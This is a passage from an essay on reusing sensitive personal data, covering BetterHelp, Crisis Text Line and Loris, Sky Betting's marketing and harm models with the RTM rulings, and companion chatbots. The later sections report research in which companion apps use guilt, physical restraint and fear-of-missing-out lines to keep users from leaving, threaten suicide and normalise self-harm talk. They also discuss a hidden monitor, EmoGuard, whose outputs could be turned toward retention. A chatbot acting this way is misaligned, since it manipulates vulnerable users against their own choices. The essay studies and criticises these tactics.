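BetterHelp settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In its public reply, it described using "limited, encrypted information" to improve its advertising as an "industry-standard practice" common among large health providers. That may well have been true, but it would show only that other companies did the same. A later reply, issued when the FTC was arranging refunds, no longer calls the practice industry-standard. The first reply also said that BetterHelp had never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions, and that nobody had paid it for information about members.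 The FTC had not accused it of any of those things. An email address can identify a person as well as a name can, and BetterHelp had no need to sell the data when it could use them to find customers.

### How Crisis Text Line ranks messages by risk

When more people text Crisis Text Line than its volunteers can answer, software scans the opening messages and moves the people who seem to be in most danger to the front of the queue.

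The first version looked for words such as "die", "overdose" and "gun". In the Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling*, the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, explains that this version gave top priority to people who wrote that they were *not* suicidal, because their messages contained the word. Once the charity had about 20 million messages, it added machine learning, which found thousands of short word combinations that signalled danger better than "suicide" did.

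Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes a later version, trained on the opening messages of people whom counsellors had rated high-risk after the conversation. It relies on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly a phrase *w* is associated with an outcome *h*, here a high-risk rating:

PMI(w, h) = log [P(h | w) / P(h)]

Suppose 2% of all conversations are high-risk, but 20% of conversations containing a certain phrase are. The ratio is then ten, so the phrase counts strongly towards a high-risk rating. If the phrase made no difference, the ratio would be one and its logarithm would be zero.

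In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the system was 90.2% accurate, with 52% fewer false alarms than the previous version and a 13% lower miss rate. As with Facebook's detector, we can't tell from an accuracy figure how many of the people flagged were really in danger, and the labels are counsellors' opinions. But a false alarm here moves one person up the queue and makes others wait longer, which does much less harm than sending police to someone's door. The benefit can be large. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a night in December 2017 when a viral Instagram post brought a record number of messages. The software moved a person who had taken an overdose to the top of the queue, and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds.

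### What Loris received, and why the board agreed

Lublin's for-profit company, Loris.ai, was formed in November 2017, and in January 2018 it obtained a licence to use conversation transcripts from which the charity had removed identifying details. Lublin was chief executive of both organisations. *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Tim Reierson, 2024) gives the dates. Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigns for reform of the charity, so he is a party to the dispute, but he cites public records. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer-service agents understand the sentiment in chats.

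The technology scholar danah boyd, a board member who now regrets the decision, gives the fullest defence of it in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). She explains that the charity needed a steady income and had refused to sell its data to insurers and others who wanted them. Companies were willing to pay for training in calming people down. The board therefore let Lublin start a separate business and gave that business controlled access to anonymised conversations. The charity kept a significant share in it, and some board members hoped for dividends. boyd voted in favour because she thought teaching more people these skills might reduce the need for a crisis line.

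The charity also relied on its terms of service and sent every texter a link to them. When Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, Crisis Text Line said that it had been open about the relationship and that the data was anonymous. It quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had once called the charity "a model steward of personal data". The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) quotes EPIC's reply that its praise was about sharing data with academic researchers and was not based on any technical review.

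### Consent given in a crisis

EPIC (2022) said it was wrong to use such private conversations for commercial research, however thoroughly the charity had anonymized them. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asked readers whether they would keep texting the service if it replied that their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. If many would stop, the terms of service had not given the charity meaningful permission.

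boyd largely agrees about the terms of service. "A ToS is not consent," she writes, and she had told colleagues from the start to assume that nobody would read the document. Reierson adds that some texters are children, and that people in crisis are probably unable to protect their own interests. Consent raises similar doubts wherever a person's self-control is impaired, as it can be in gambling.

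A serious argument against requiring detailed consent is that a long form could drive away someone who needs an answer within seconds. boyd supports calling the emergency services without a texter's agreement when their life is in immediate danger. Gunther Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, notes that emergency medicine makes similar exceptions and that researchers can usually reuse anonymised data without explicit consent. But Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published Reierson's commentary, suggests that the charity's main mistake was to promise never to share data commercially and then do so. In 2016 the charity told researchers "no commercial use. Never ever ever". Reierson found that this line had gone from its website by late July 2017, less than four months before Loris existed.

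The emergency argument justifies rescuing people without their consent, but not licensing their conversations to Loris without it. Sharing the data with Loris was not urgent, so Crisis Text Line could have left out conversations with anyone who had not agreed to commercial use. That would have given Loris far less data, which may be why nobody seems to have proposed it.

Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement three days after the Politico story. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, it said it had asked Loris to delete the data, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. The charity did not say what would happen to any models Loris had already trained. Dena Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, later wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the charity had cut all ties with Loris in 2022, had required it to return or delete the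 data, and had made no money from the relationship.

### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Anonymisation, by contrast, hides whom the data describe but lets the holder use them for anything. The FTC's case against BetterHelp rested mainly on broken promises and missing consent, but parts of the resulting order come close to purpose limitation. BetterHelp must record why it collects each type of information and who made the decision, keep the information only as long as that purpose requires, and have controls that prevent other uses.

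The hard part is deciding which purposes are compatible. Crisis Text Line first stored conversations so that a texter could resume one later. It then used them to train counsellors, improve the ranking of messages, and support outside research. Texters had not explicitly agreed to these uses, but boyd defends each of them because it could help people in crisis. Improving the ranking is the easiest to defend, since the next person to text in an emergency benefits directly. But boyd justified Loris in much the same way, as a means of spreading empathy, and the result was software for customer-service departments. A purpose as broad as "helping people in crisis" can justify almost any use, so the rule works only if the organisation states its purposes narrowly and in advance.

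### Three kinds of second use

BetterHelp used people's own data to target them with advertisements when they had opened an account but not paid. This was manipulative on Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence, because BetterHelp targeted them using information it had promised to keep private, so they had little chance of working out why they saw the advertisements. It resembles the imagined case in which Uber secretly times its messages for when a driver has bills due. On Noggle's account, whether it was manipulative depends on whether the advertisement leads the person into a mistake. An accurate reminder about therapy would not do this to someone who wants therapy, but an advertisement that played on their fear of being alone might.

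Facebook also used data from BetterHelp's users to find similar people to show advertisements to. This breached the users' trust, but it did not use their data to influence them. The people it could manipulate are the strangers who saw the advertisements. They had never answered BetterHelp's questions and could not know that Facebook picked them because they resembled people who had. If the shared trait is a vulnerability and the advertisement exploits it, that is also manipulation. The complaint does not show that BetterHelp's advertisements did this, and the service advertised was at least meant to help.

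Training an unrelated product on people's pleas for help breaks their trust, because they would probably have refused, but it does not manipulate them. Loris did not use the Crisis Text Line conversations to influence the texters' choices. Facebook's use of BetterHelp's data to improve its own advertising products was similar, although better advertising products could later help someone manipulate other users.

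The clearest manipulation in either case came before any data was used for business, when BetterHelp gave people false assurances that led them to disclose their health information. This was trickery in Noggle's sense if the company knew the assurances were false. It may not have known at first, because the FTC found that neither the head of marketing nor the analyst regularly read the privacy policy. Ignorance is a weaker excuse after February 2020, when news reports exposed the sharing. BetterHelp then gave its customer-service staff a script for telling worried customers that their health information was "not exposed" to Facebook.

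## Sky Betting: one customer seen by a marketing model and a harm model

BetterHelp and Crisis Text Line collected data to help people and later found a business use for it. An online betting company uses customer data for both purposes from the start. It studies how customers gamble to sell them more bets, and British rules also require it to look for signs that gambling is harming them. A lawsuit against Sky Betting and Gaming, a British operator now owned by the betting group Flutter, shows how the company applied both kinds of analysis to one man, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity.

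RTM activated his account in April 2017 and gambled compulsively. Sky Betting suspended the account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026). RTM later sued for his losses and distress, arguing that the company had used his data unlawfully to market to him. The High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal set that judgment aside in April 2026, so no finding that Sky Betting broke the law in his case currently stands. None of the company's five grounds of appeal challenged the trial judge's account of how the company decided which customers should stop receiving offers.

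### The marketing model

At any one time Sky Betting held about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and kept updating them with live data, according to evidence reported in Computer Weekly's *High Court*. These included the customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether the customer was "high value". Outside suppliers provided more data points, including 19,000 from Iovation.

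The company used this data to build propensity models, which estimate how likely a customer is to do a particular thing. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes one that identified people who bet on sport before or after matches and might be persuaded to bet during them. Another estimated which bingo players would try side games. A third flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could make them better offers, although a sudden burst of gambling is also one of the first things a harm model should detect.

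The marketing team measured how customers responded to each campaign and used the results to plan the next. The trial judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, called this "something of a continuous feedback loop". A compulsive gambler may take up an offer because of the compulsion, but a marketing model records the response as a success and recommends more offers. In August 2018 alone, Sky Betting selected RTM for 114 email campaigns, nearly four a day. Some of the offers expired quickly, and he responded to marketing even while he was playing, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by Bailiwick Express.

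Sky Betting argued that the customer must have noticed how closely its marketing fitted him. The judge accepted his evidence that he was "genuinely astounded" to learn that the operation existed and how large it was. Whether this was hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense depends on how much weight we give to the privacy notices, which mentioned tailored advertising but which he never read. Klenk's test is easier to apply. A propensity model selects people by how likely they are to respond, whether or not the offer gives them any reason to bet, so marketing that relies only on its scores is manipulative by Klenk's test.

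### The harm model

Sky Betting also had a system for marketing suppression, meant to stop offers to customers whose gambling looked harmful. It never rated RTM as risky enough to stop his offers. The judge found that the company had set the financial triggers too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even though he was gambling away everything he had and whatever else he could get.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that marketing stops once a customer loses £5,000 in a month. Someone who takes home £2,000 a month could lose all of it and another £2,000 in borrowed money and still receive offers, while a rich customer might lose £5,000 without hardship. The share of income lost would be a much better guide to harm than the amount. If the limit were a quarter of monthly income, offers to the first customer would stop after £500 in losses. But the company would have to find out what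 its customers earn, and many would resent being asked.

The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be the ones most at risk of harm, if someone with complete information assessed them for safety. This makes it expensive to suppress marketing to customers at risk. Facebook loses almost nothing when it shows a worried user a helpline number, but a betting company that correctly flags a compulsive gambler stops marketing to one of its best customers. The mailing's profit may come from the very people a safeguard should remove from the list, as in the invented example of an offer that pays only when aimed at distressed users.

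That gives a company a motive to set high thresholds, but it doesn't prove that Sky Betting acted on that motive. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, separately investigated the company's advertising cookies and reprimanded it in September 2024 for using them without consent. The ICO found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. Sky Betting says it has significantly changed its controls since RTM's time.

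### What RTM clicked, and why the High Court said it was not consent

British law requires a company to get consent before it puts non-essential cookies on someone's device or sends them unsolicited marketing emails. RTM clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account. Sky Betting recorded that he opted in to marketing on 26 July 2017, though he did not remember doing so, and the emails began two days later. The following spring, the company asked all its customers to renew their consent because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect. According to its records, RTM ticked four boxes and kept his marketing preferences as they were. He said that if he had ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

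Collins Rice held that this was not valid consent. She said the law required that a person either actually understood and agreed or made a fully autonomous decision not to bother with the details, and that the company had evidence of one or the other. She found that RTM had done neither, because his clicking was tied to a craving to gamble. She acknowledged that even an excellent consent process would sometimes fail with a customer like him, but held that the company had to bear that risk. She pointed out that betting companies don't need to market to customers to let them gamble, and do so for their own commercial reasons. The UK Human Rights Blog (2025) noted that she confined the decision to RTM's circumstances and the period in question.

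### The objective test of consent

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the Court of Appeal replaced this approach with an objective test. The company must prove that the customer took some clear action that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this action was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court judges these qualities from the communications between the two sides and the general structure of their relationship. The company doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind.

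Earlier European cases show the kinds of practices such a test can identify. In *Planet 49*, an online lottery used a box that was already ticked, and the court held that failing to untick it was not consent. In *Orange Romania*, a telephone company made customers fill in an extra form if they did not want it to keep copies of their identity documents. The court thought this was likely to interfere with their freedom to refuse. The court did not need to know anything about an individual customer's state of mind in either case.

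Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the appeal judgment, gave several reasons for leaving vulnerability out. The legislation defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, which is something other people can observe. Businesses also could not comply with a subjective test, because no website could detect that a customer was secretly addicted or was ticking the box because a blackmailer had told them to. The same definition of consent applies to every business, so sellers of alcohol and many others would face the same risk. The law generally holds people with mental capacity to their decisions, including unwise ones. The trial judge had accepted that RTM had capacity and that he wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it".

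Warby accepted that the kind of customers a business has can still matter. A betting company, for instance, might have to use especially simple and clear language. But that duty depends on its customers as a group, so it would be the same whether or not RTM was addicted.

The argument from impossibility is strong when a company has no way of knowing about a customer's vulnerability, but weaker when the company is a betting firm that monitors every bet. Sky Betting and the ICO proposed a compromise in which a customer's vulnerability would count if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected this too, because courts would have to decide whether the customer had a disorder, whether it had impaired the decision, and what the company knew, and the company might have to prove that it had not known. He also observed that the GDPR has special rules on consent for children, which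 suggests that companies have no general duty to investigate other customers.

Oddly, if a company's harm model correctly identifies a customer as a compulsive gambler, and he then ticks a well-designed box agreeing to daily offers, the company's knowledge has no bearing on whether he has consented.

The design of the box is still open to challenge, and many gambling sites may have flawed designs. Researchers at Swansea University audited 624 licensed British gambling sites and found at least one apparent breach in the cookie banners of 86%, according to The News International's *86% of UK gambling sites are breaking data privacy law* (2026). On 24% of the sites, users had no way to turn tracking off.

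### What the appeal overturned

| Question | High Court, January 2025 (set aside) | Court of Appeal, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does consent depend on? | Partly the person's state of mind and autonomy | What the person did and how the company asked |
| Did RTM signal agreement to marketing in July 2017? | Too little evidence of what he had done | Yes, most likely by ticking a box |
| Did Sky Betting use cookies to personalise its direct marketing to him? | Yes | There was no evidence that it did |
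| Was profiling him for marketing unlawful? | Yes, since he had not consented | Finding overturned, because it rested on the other errors |

According to the evidence, Sky Betting built its customer profiles mainly from their transactions, so the marketing model could get the information it needed from the bets themselves. Sky Betting used cookies for advertisements on social media and other websites, which RTM had not complained about. But it accepts that its way of getting consent to cookies was inadequate before the 2018 changes.

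The High Court judge called the company's profiling "parasitic" in a narrow legal sense, meaning that it had no purpose apart from the marketing and so no separate legal justification. Several headlines quoted the word as if she had been condemning the profiling. On appeal, Warby agreed with the company that her finding about profiling depended on her mistakes.

The court sent the case back to the High Court but left the scope of the rehearing for further argument. It has not decided whether RTM's opt-in of July 2017 met the four criteria, or whether the 2018 consent process was good enough in general. CMS's *Court of Appeal overturns landmark data protection ruling* points out that RTM's claims of unfair processing and of breaches of other data-protection principles, including purpose limitation, also remain undecided.

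On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his points. The case summary for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues but doesn't specify which the judges will hear. The first is whether consent is purely objective, and the other two are about the Court of Appeal's procedure. The objective test is therefore the law for now, but it may not be settled.

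### Fair processing as another route

Data-protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly, even when they have consent. Warby suggested a claimant might argue that processing was unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had overridden the person's will or impaired their ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code for protecting vulnerable people. He also thought that a customer who told the company about such a condition might be unable to give "unambiguous" consent.

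For a company with a harm model, the important words in this suggestion are "should have known". If only actual knowledge counted, the company's safest policy would be to set the thresholds high and learn as little as possible. A duty to notice what is plain in its data would remove much of the advantage of not knowing. It would also make the two-model problem a legal one, because a company that can predict which customers will bet during a match would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have noticed they were in trouble.

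This route is still only a possibility. RTM had not argued his case that way. His complaints of unfairness were about the privacy notices. He said they gave consent as the basis for processing when there was none, and did not make the company's various purposes clear. At trial, Sky Betting conceded that a gambling company cannot rely on its "legitimate interests", an alternative to consent, to market to someone it has grounds to recognise as a problem gambler. The trial judge made no finding that it had such grounds in RTM's case.

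Suing for negligence looks less promising. In 2025 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a man who had lost over £1 million with Betfair, another Flutter company, and confirmed that operators owe gamblers no general duty of care (Clifford Chance, 2025). The family of Luke Ashton, who took his own life, then brought a claim against Betfair's operator. The Irish Times' *Flutter's Betfair unit targeted gambling addict, London court hears in landmark case* (2026) reported the accusation that the company had made his addiction worse.

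The High Court dismissed the Ashton claim in November 2026 and refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, reports that the ruling also narrows when an operator can be held to have known of a customer's disorder. The ruling doesn't decide what a company "should have known" under the separate legal duty of fair processing, but operators will presumably cite it.

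### What the gambling rules require

Because private claims are this difficult, most of the pressure on operators comes from the regulator. One aim of licensing under the Gambling Act 2005 is to protect children and other vulnerable people from harm and exploitation. The Gambling Commission issues the licences, attaches codes of practice to them, and can fine operators or revoke their licences.

The current code is stricter than the one that applied when RTM was gambling. From the moment a customer opens an account, online operators must watch for signs of harm, including how much the customer spends, how long they play, how their behaviour changes and what they tell customer services. When an operator finds "strong indicators of harm", it must act promptly through automated processes, stop marketing to that customer and prevent them from taking up new bonuses. A member of staff must then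 review each automated action, and the customer can contest it. Under the code, a high enough harm score should therefore override the customer's commercial score.

Each operator defines "strong indicators" in its own procedures, so a company could build the required system and still set a trigger that a customer like RTM would never reach. The Commission can challenge a poor definition, but only after finding it. It has also introduced some fixed thresholds. In February 2025 it lowered one of these to £150 in net deposits over 30 days, above which the operator must check public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy. This is far more likely to catch a person of modest means than a threshold in the thousands of pounds, although someone can be gambling away their wages long before they appear in a bankruptcy register.

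### Self-exclusion as consent given in advance

Gamblers in Britain can ask to be locked out, which is called self-exclusion, either by a single company or through GAMSTOP, a national scheme that every licensed online operator must join. GAMSTOP offers minimum terms of six months, one year or five years, and the person cannot cancel early. An operator that receives a self-exclusion request must take steps to remove the person from its marketing databases within two days.

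Self-exclusion is consent given in advance to interference that the person may later resist. Philosophers often compare such arrangements to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens and told them to ignore his orders to untie him. An operator that turns away a self-excluded customer is overriding what he wants that evening, but on his own earlier instructions. Because he chose the restriction himself, the refusal is much easier to defend against the charge of paternalism than a ban devised by the company, and it answers the Kantian objection better than an accurate detector could.

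In compulsive gambling, the earlier decision can have special authority because the person expects the later wish and asks for protection from that wish specifically. People are still entitled to change their minds, and the fixed term limits how long one decision can bind them.

Self-exclusion also avoids the problem of detection. The company doesn't need to estimate anyone's vulnerability or risk setting a threshold too high, because the customer has asked for the restriction. But it helps only people who recognise that they have a problem and act on it. A harm model is meant for people who don't, such as RTM, who was still opting in to marketing, or at least not objecting to it, when he most needed it to stop.

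### Whether contacting heavy losers reduces their losses

Besides blocking offers, a gambling company can tell customers about their losses. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Reaching Out to Big Losers*, a randomised trial with Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. They took customers from the top 0.5% by annual spending and formed 1,003 groups of three similar people. In each group, one person received a telephone call, one a letter and one no contact. The calls and letters gave the customer's spending over the past year, in a style meant to help them reflect on it without lecturing them.

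The researchers measured theoretical loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the share the company expects to keep. A person who stakes £1,000 on games where the company expects to keep 10% has a theoretical loss of £100, whatever they actually win or lose. Over the next 12 weeks, theoretical loss fell by 29% among people who were telephoned, 15% among those sent a letter, and 3% among those not contacted.

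These are large effects for one contact, and because customers were assigned at random, a change already under way is unlikely to explain them. Automated messages may have less effect, since the telephone call worked better than the letter and involved a conversation with a trained person. The trial also measured gambling only with Norsk Tipping, so some customers may have moved their betting elsewhere. A state-owned company may be more willing than a private one to telephone its biggest spenders and risk losing almost a third of their business. Norsk Tipping chose these customers by how much they spent, which any marketing department already knows, so it needed no harm model to find them.

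## Companion apps: reading a user's feelings to protect them or to keep them talking

Companion apps are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Their users often tell them how they feel, whereas a betting company has to work out a customer's state from stakes and log-in times. Replika gives each user a customisable companion, and Character.AI hosts millions of characters that its users have created. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research cited in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Most of these apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they generally earn more when people stay longer.

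It is unclear whether companion apps are good for their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies linking heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, others finding that chatbots reduced loneliness, and one finding no measurable effect on dependence or social health. In 2025 one group of researchers documented how companion apps use emotional appeals to keep people from leaving. Another built a monitor to prevent such chatbots from harming vulnerable people.

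### What the apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched the logs of three chatbots for 60 common parting phrases and found them in 12% to 23% of conversations. They appeared in more than half of very long conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to signal that they are about to leave.

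The researchers then tested six apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish) in 200 conversations each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of casual messages with the app. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the app had no history to draw on. Only the apps' side of these 1,200 conversations was real, though the paper's abstract describes the farewells as "real".

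Two of the authors sorted the replies into six manipulative tactics and counted only those they agreed on. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. This shows that a companion app can work without these tactics, but one app isn't enough to show that the business model is the reason. Chai carries advertisements and still had less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's rate.

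One objection is that users want some of this fiction. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character that grabs the user's wrist may have been written to be possessive. The objection is weaker for Replika, which is presented as a caring companion. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for such lines or the models learned them in training.

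### How long people stayed, and why

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then learned that their required time was over and had to send a farewell. Jessie replied with one of six fixed lines, five of them based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

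| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A polite goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint | Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
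| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Guilt | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. Every line the researchers tested kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The study's best-known figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line. It sounds larger than it is because people who got a polite goodbye sent hardly any. The most effective line kept people about 80 seconds longer.

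Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt. Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out line worked. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five lines but not the extra time, which fits people stopping briefly to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

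This looks like manipulation on Noggle's account. The lines that use guilt or restraint are a form of pressure, because they make leaving unpleasant for someone who has decided to leave. The promise of "one more thing" is trickery if the character has nothing worth hearing.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the fear-of-missing-out line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 people read a short exchange and said how they would react. The guilt and restraint lines made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The fear-of-missing-out line did neither, so the tactic that keeps people chatting longest also seems to harm a company least. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" this form of manipulation. His own data are a little more encouraging, because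 participants rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), Harvard VPAL's summary of the research, adds that curiosity has less effect on people who think they are being intentionally manipulated.

### Whether the apps respond to mood or only to the goodbye

The study shows that apps respond to a goodbye, which signals that a user intends to leave rather than how they feel. Because the audit did not vary the user's mood and the experiments used fixed replies, the study does not show that apps detect which users are lonely and press them harder to stay.

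In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One man told his companion that he felt down, and after talking about it he said he felt better. The companion then asked him to describe the better feeling and offered to keep sweet-talking him. When another man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When a woman tried to break up with a character, it threatened suicide. Another woman's quarrels with her companion used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay to make up. The study had few participants, and some were recruited because they had posted about their relationships, so it can't be used to estimate how common any of this is.

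An app can do this without a separate mood detector, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how replies depend on what the user has disclosed. They used an AI model to label about 47,000 turns of conversation, sorting users' messages by state, such as distress or a request for help, and chatbots' replies by type, such as advice or a follow-up question. They then estimated the probability of each type of reply given the user's state. Replika responded to distress mainly with follow-up questions, whereas GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. Over four weeks, the probability that GPT-4.1 would respond to emotional distress with a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week.

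Chu and colleagues count that fall as a failure, because follow-up questions help a distressed person think a problem through. Chen and Hiniker list the same questions among the tactics companion apps use to get people to stay. Both can be right, since a good friend would ask about someone's bad day, and a team trying to retain users would want every message to end with a question. The estimated probabilities can't separate the two motives because they describe only what a chatbot does. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that the same information could help someone target vulnerable users to keep them engaged.

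Attachment may matter more than passing mood. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that farewell tactics will work better on people who are more attached to their companions. This has not been tested, and a 15-minute chat with Jessie is probably too short to test it. A companion's support can itself create the attachment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a woman who told her companion that it had helped keep her alive, and later that she felt "really guilty" for not spending more time with it. The same chatbot had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse.

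Some apps also ask users directly about their mental health. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, found such questions in Replika's sign-up survey, which resembles BetterHelp's questionnaire. When the researchers told five apps that they were about to unsubscribe and delete them, Nomi answered "Wait, please don't go!" and Replika asked why, while HiWaifu's character walked away. The privacy terms of Linky and Nomi allowed the companies to use personal data for "any purpose", the opposite of purpose limitation. Rauh and colleagues did not test whether any app uses information about a person's mental health to tailor its pleas for them to stay. Neither they nor De Freitas and colleagues report a reply from the companies.

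### How companions treat users in danger

Companion apps seem to be better at keeping users than at protecting them. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations in which an AI model played someone with suicidal thoughts or a suicide plan. A second model counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as endorsing the user's hopelessness or drawing them away from other people. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. Grok 4.3, which is general-purpose, averaged 12, so poor results are not limited to companion apps. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), which covers 1,674 simulated dialogues, Replika frequently mirrored or normalised talk of self-harm.

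In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) had already tried to measure and prevent this sort of harm. EmoEval, the part of their system that measures it, uses GPT-4o to play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. Each patient follows a profile of beliefs and coping habits of the kind used in cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinical psychologists wrote the profiles, taking inspiration from published summaries of therapy sessions. The simulated patient fills in a clinical questionnaire, talks to a character for ten rounds, then fills in the questionnaire again with access to the chat history. The questionnaires are the PHQ-9 for depression, the Peters Delusions Inventory for delusions and the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale for psychosis.

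Qiu and colleagues tested four popular Character.AI characters in two chat styles. The deterioration rate is the share of *N* conversations after which the patient's score *S* was higher than before:

R = (1/N) Σ 1(S_final > S_initial)

On average, mental state worsened in 34% and 45% of depression simulations in the two styles, 48% and 40% of psychosis simulations, and 92% and 95% of delusion simulations. The headline figure of more than 34.4% is the lowest of these six averages, and it counts any rise in the score, however small. Clinicians regard a change of five points as meaningful on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. In the worse of the two styles, about 10% of depression conversations produced a rise that large.

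None of these figures estimates how many real users get worse. GPT-4o read the transcripts and answered the questionnaires, so the scores show how it expects such patients to respond. The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, which ten rounds of chat can't change. Each condition had only three simulated patients. The characters were a demon, the Joker, a sadistic villain and a manipulative chief executive, with no kindly character for comparison, and another part of the system steered the talk towards sensitive subjects. Qiu and colleagues say that the results do not generalise to real people. Researchers can still use the simulations to compare two versions of a chatbot without putting patients at risk.

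### What EmoGuard does

EmoGuard, the protective half, sits between the user and the character and reviews the conversation after every three turns. Its Emotion Watcher looks for distress, frustration or struggle. The Thought Refiner looks for biases, contradictions and flawed assumptions in the user's thinking, and the Dialog Guide suggests constructive ways for the character to respond. A Manager condenses their output into one piece of advice that suits the character's personality. The advice goes to the chatbot, so the user sees only a gentler reply. Unless the app discloses the monitor, this is hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense.

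When a simulated patient's depression score rises by three points or more, EmoGuard can also have an AI model playing a psychologist look for the cause in the transcript, then add the lesson to its modules' instructions.

Qiu and colleagues tried EmoGuard on two of the riskier combinations of character and style. With it in place, no simulated patient got worse by five points or more, even before EmoGuard had learned from any failures. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two different starting rates for each combination: 29.2% and 9.4% for the chief executive, and 8.3% and 4.2% for the demon. In a separate test with a character running on two OpenAI models, deterioration fell moderately at first and by more than half after further rounds of learning. EmoGuard learned from EmoEval's results and was also scored on EmoEval, so those later gains may partly reflect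 learning to do well on this particular test.

### The same outputs in an app that wants longer sessions

Qiu and colleagues do not suggest using EmoGuard to retain users. The last column of this table is an inference from what the modules produce.

| Module | Output | Protective use | Possible use for retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion Watcher | Signs of distress or frustration | Soften the next reply | Choose when to plead with the user to stay |
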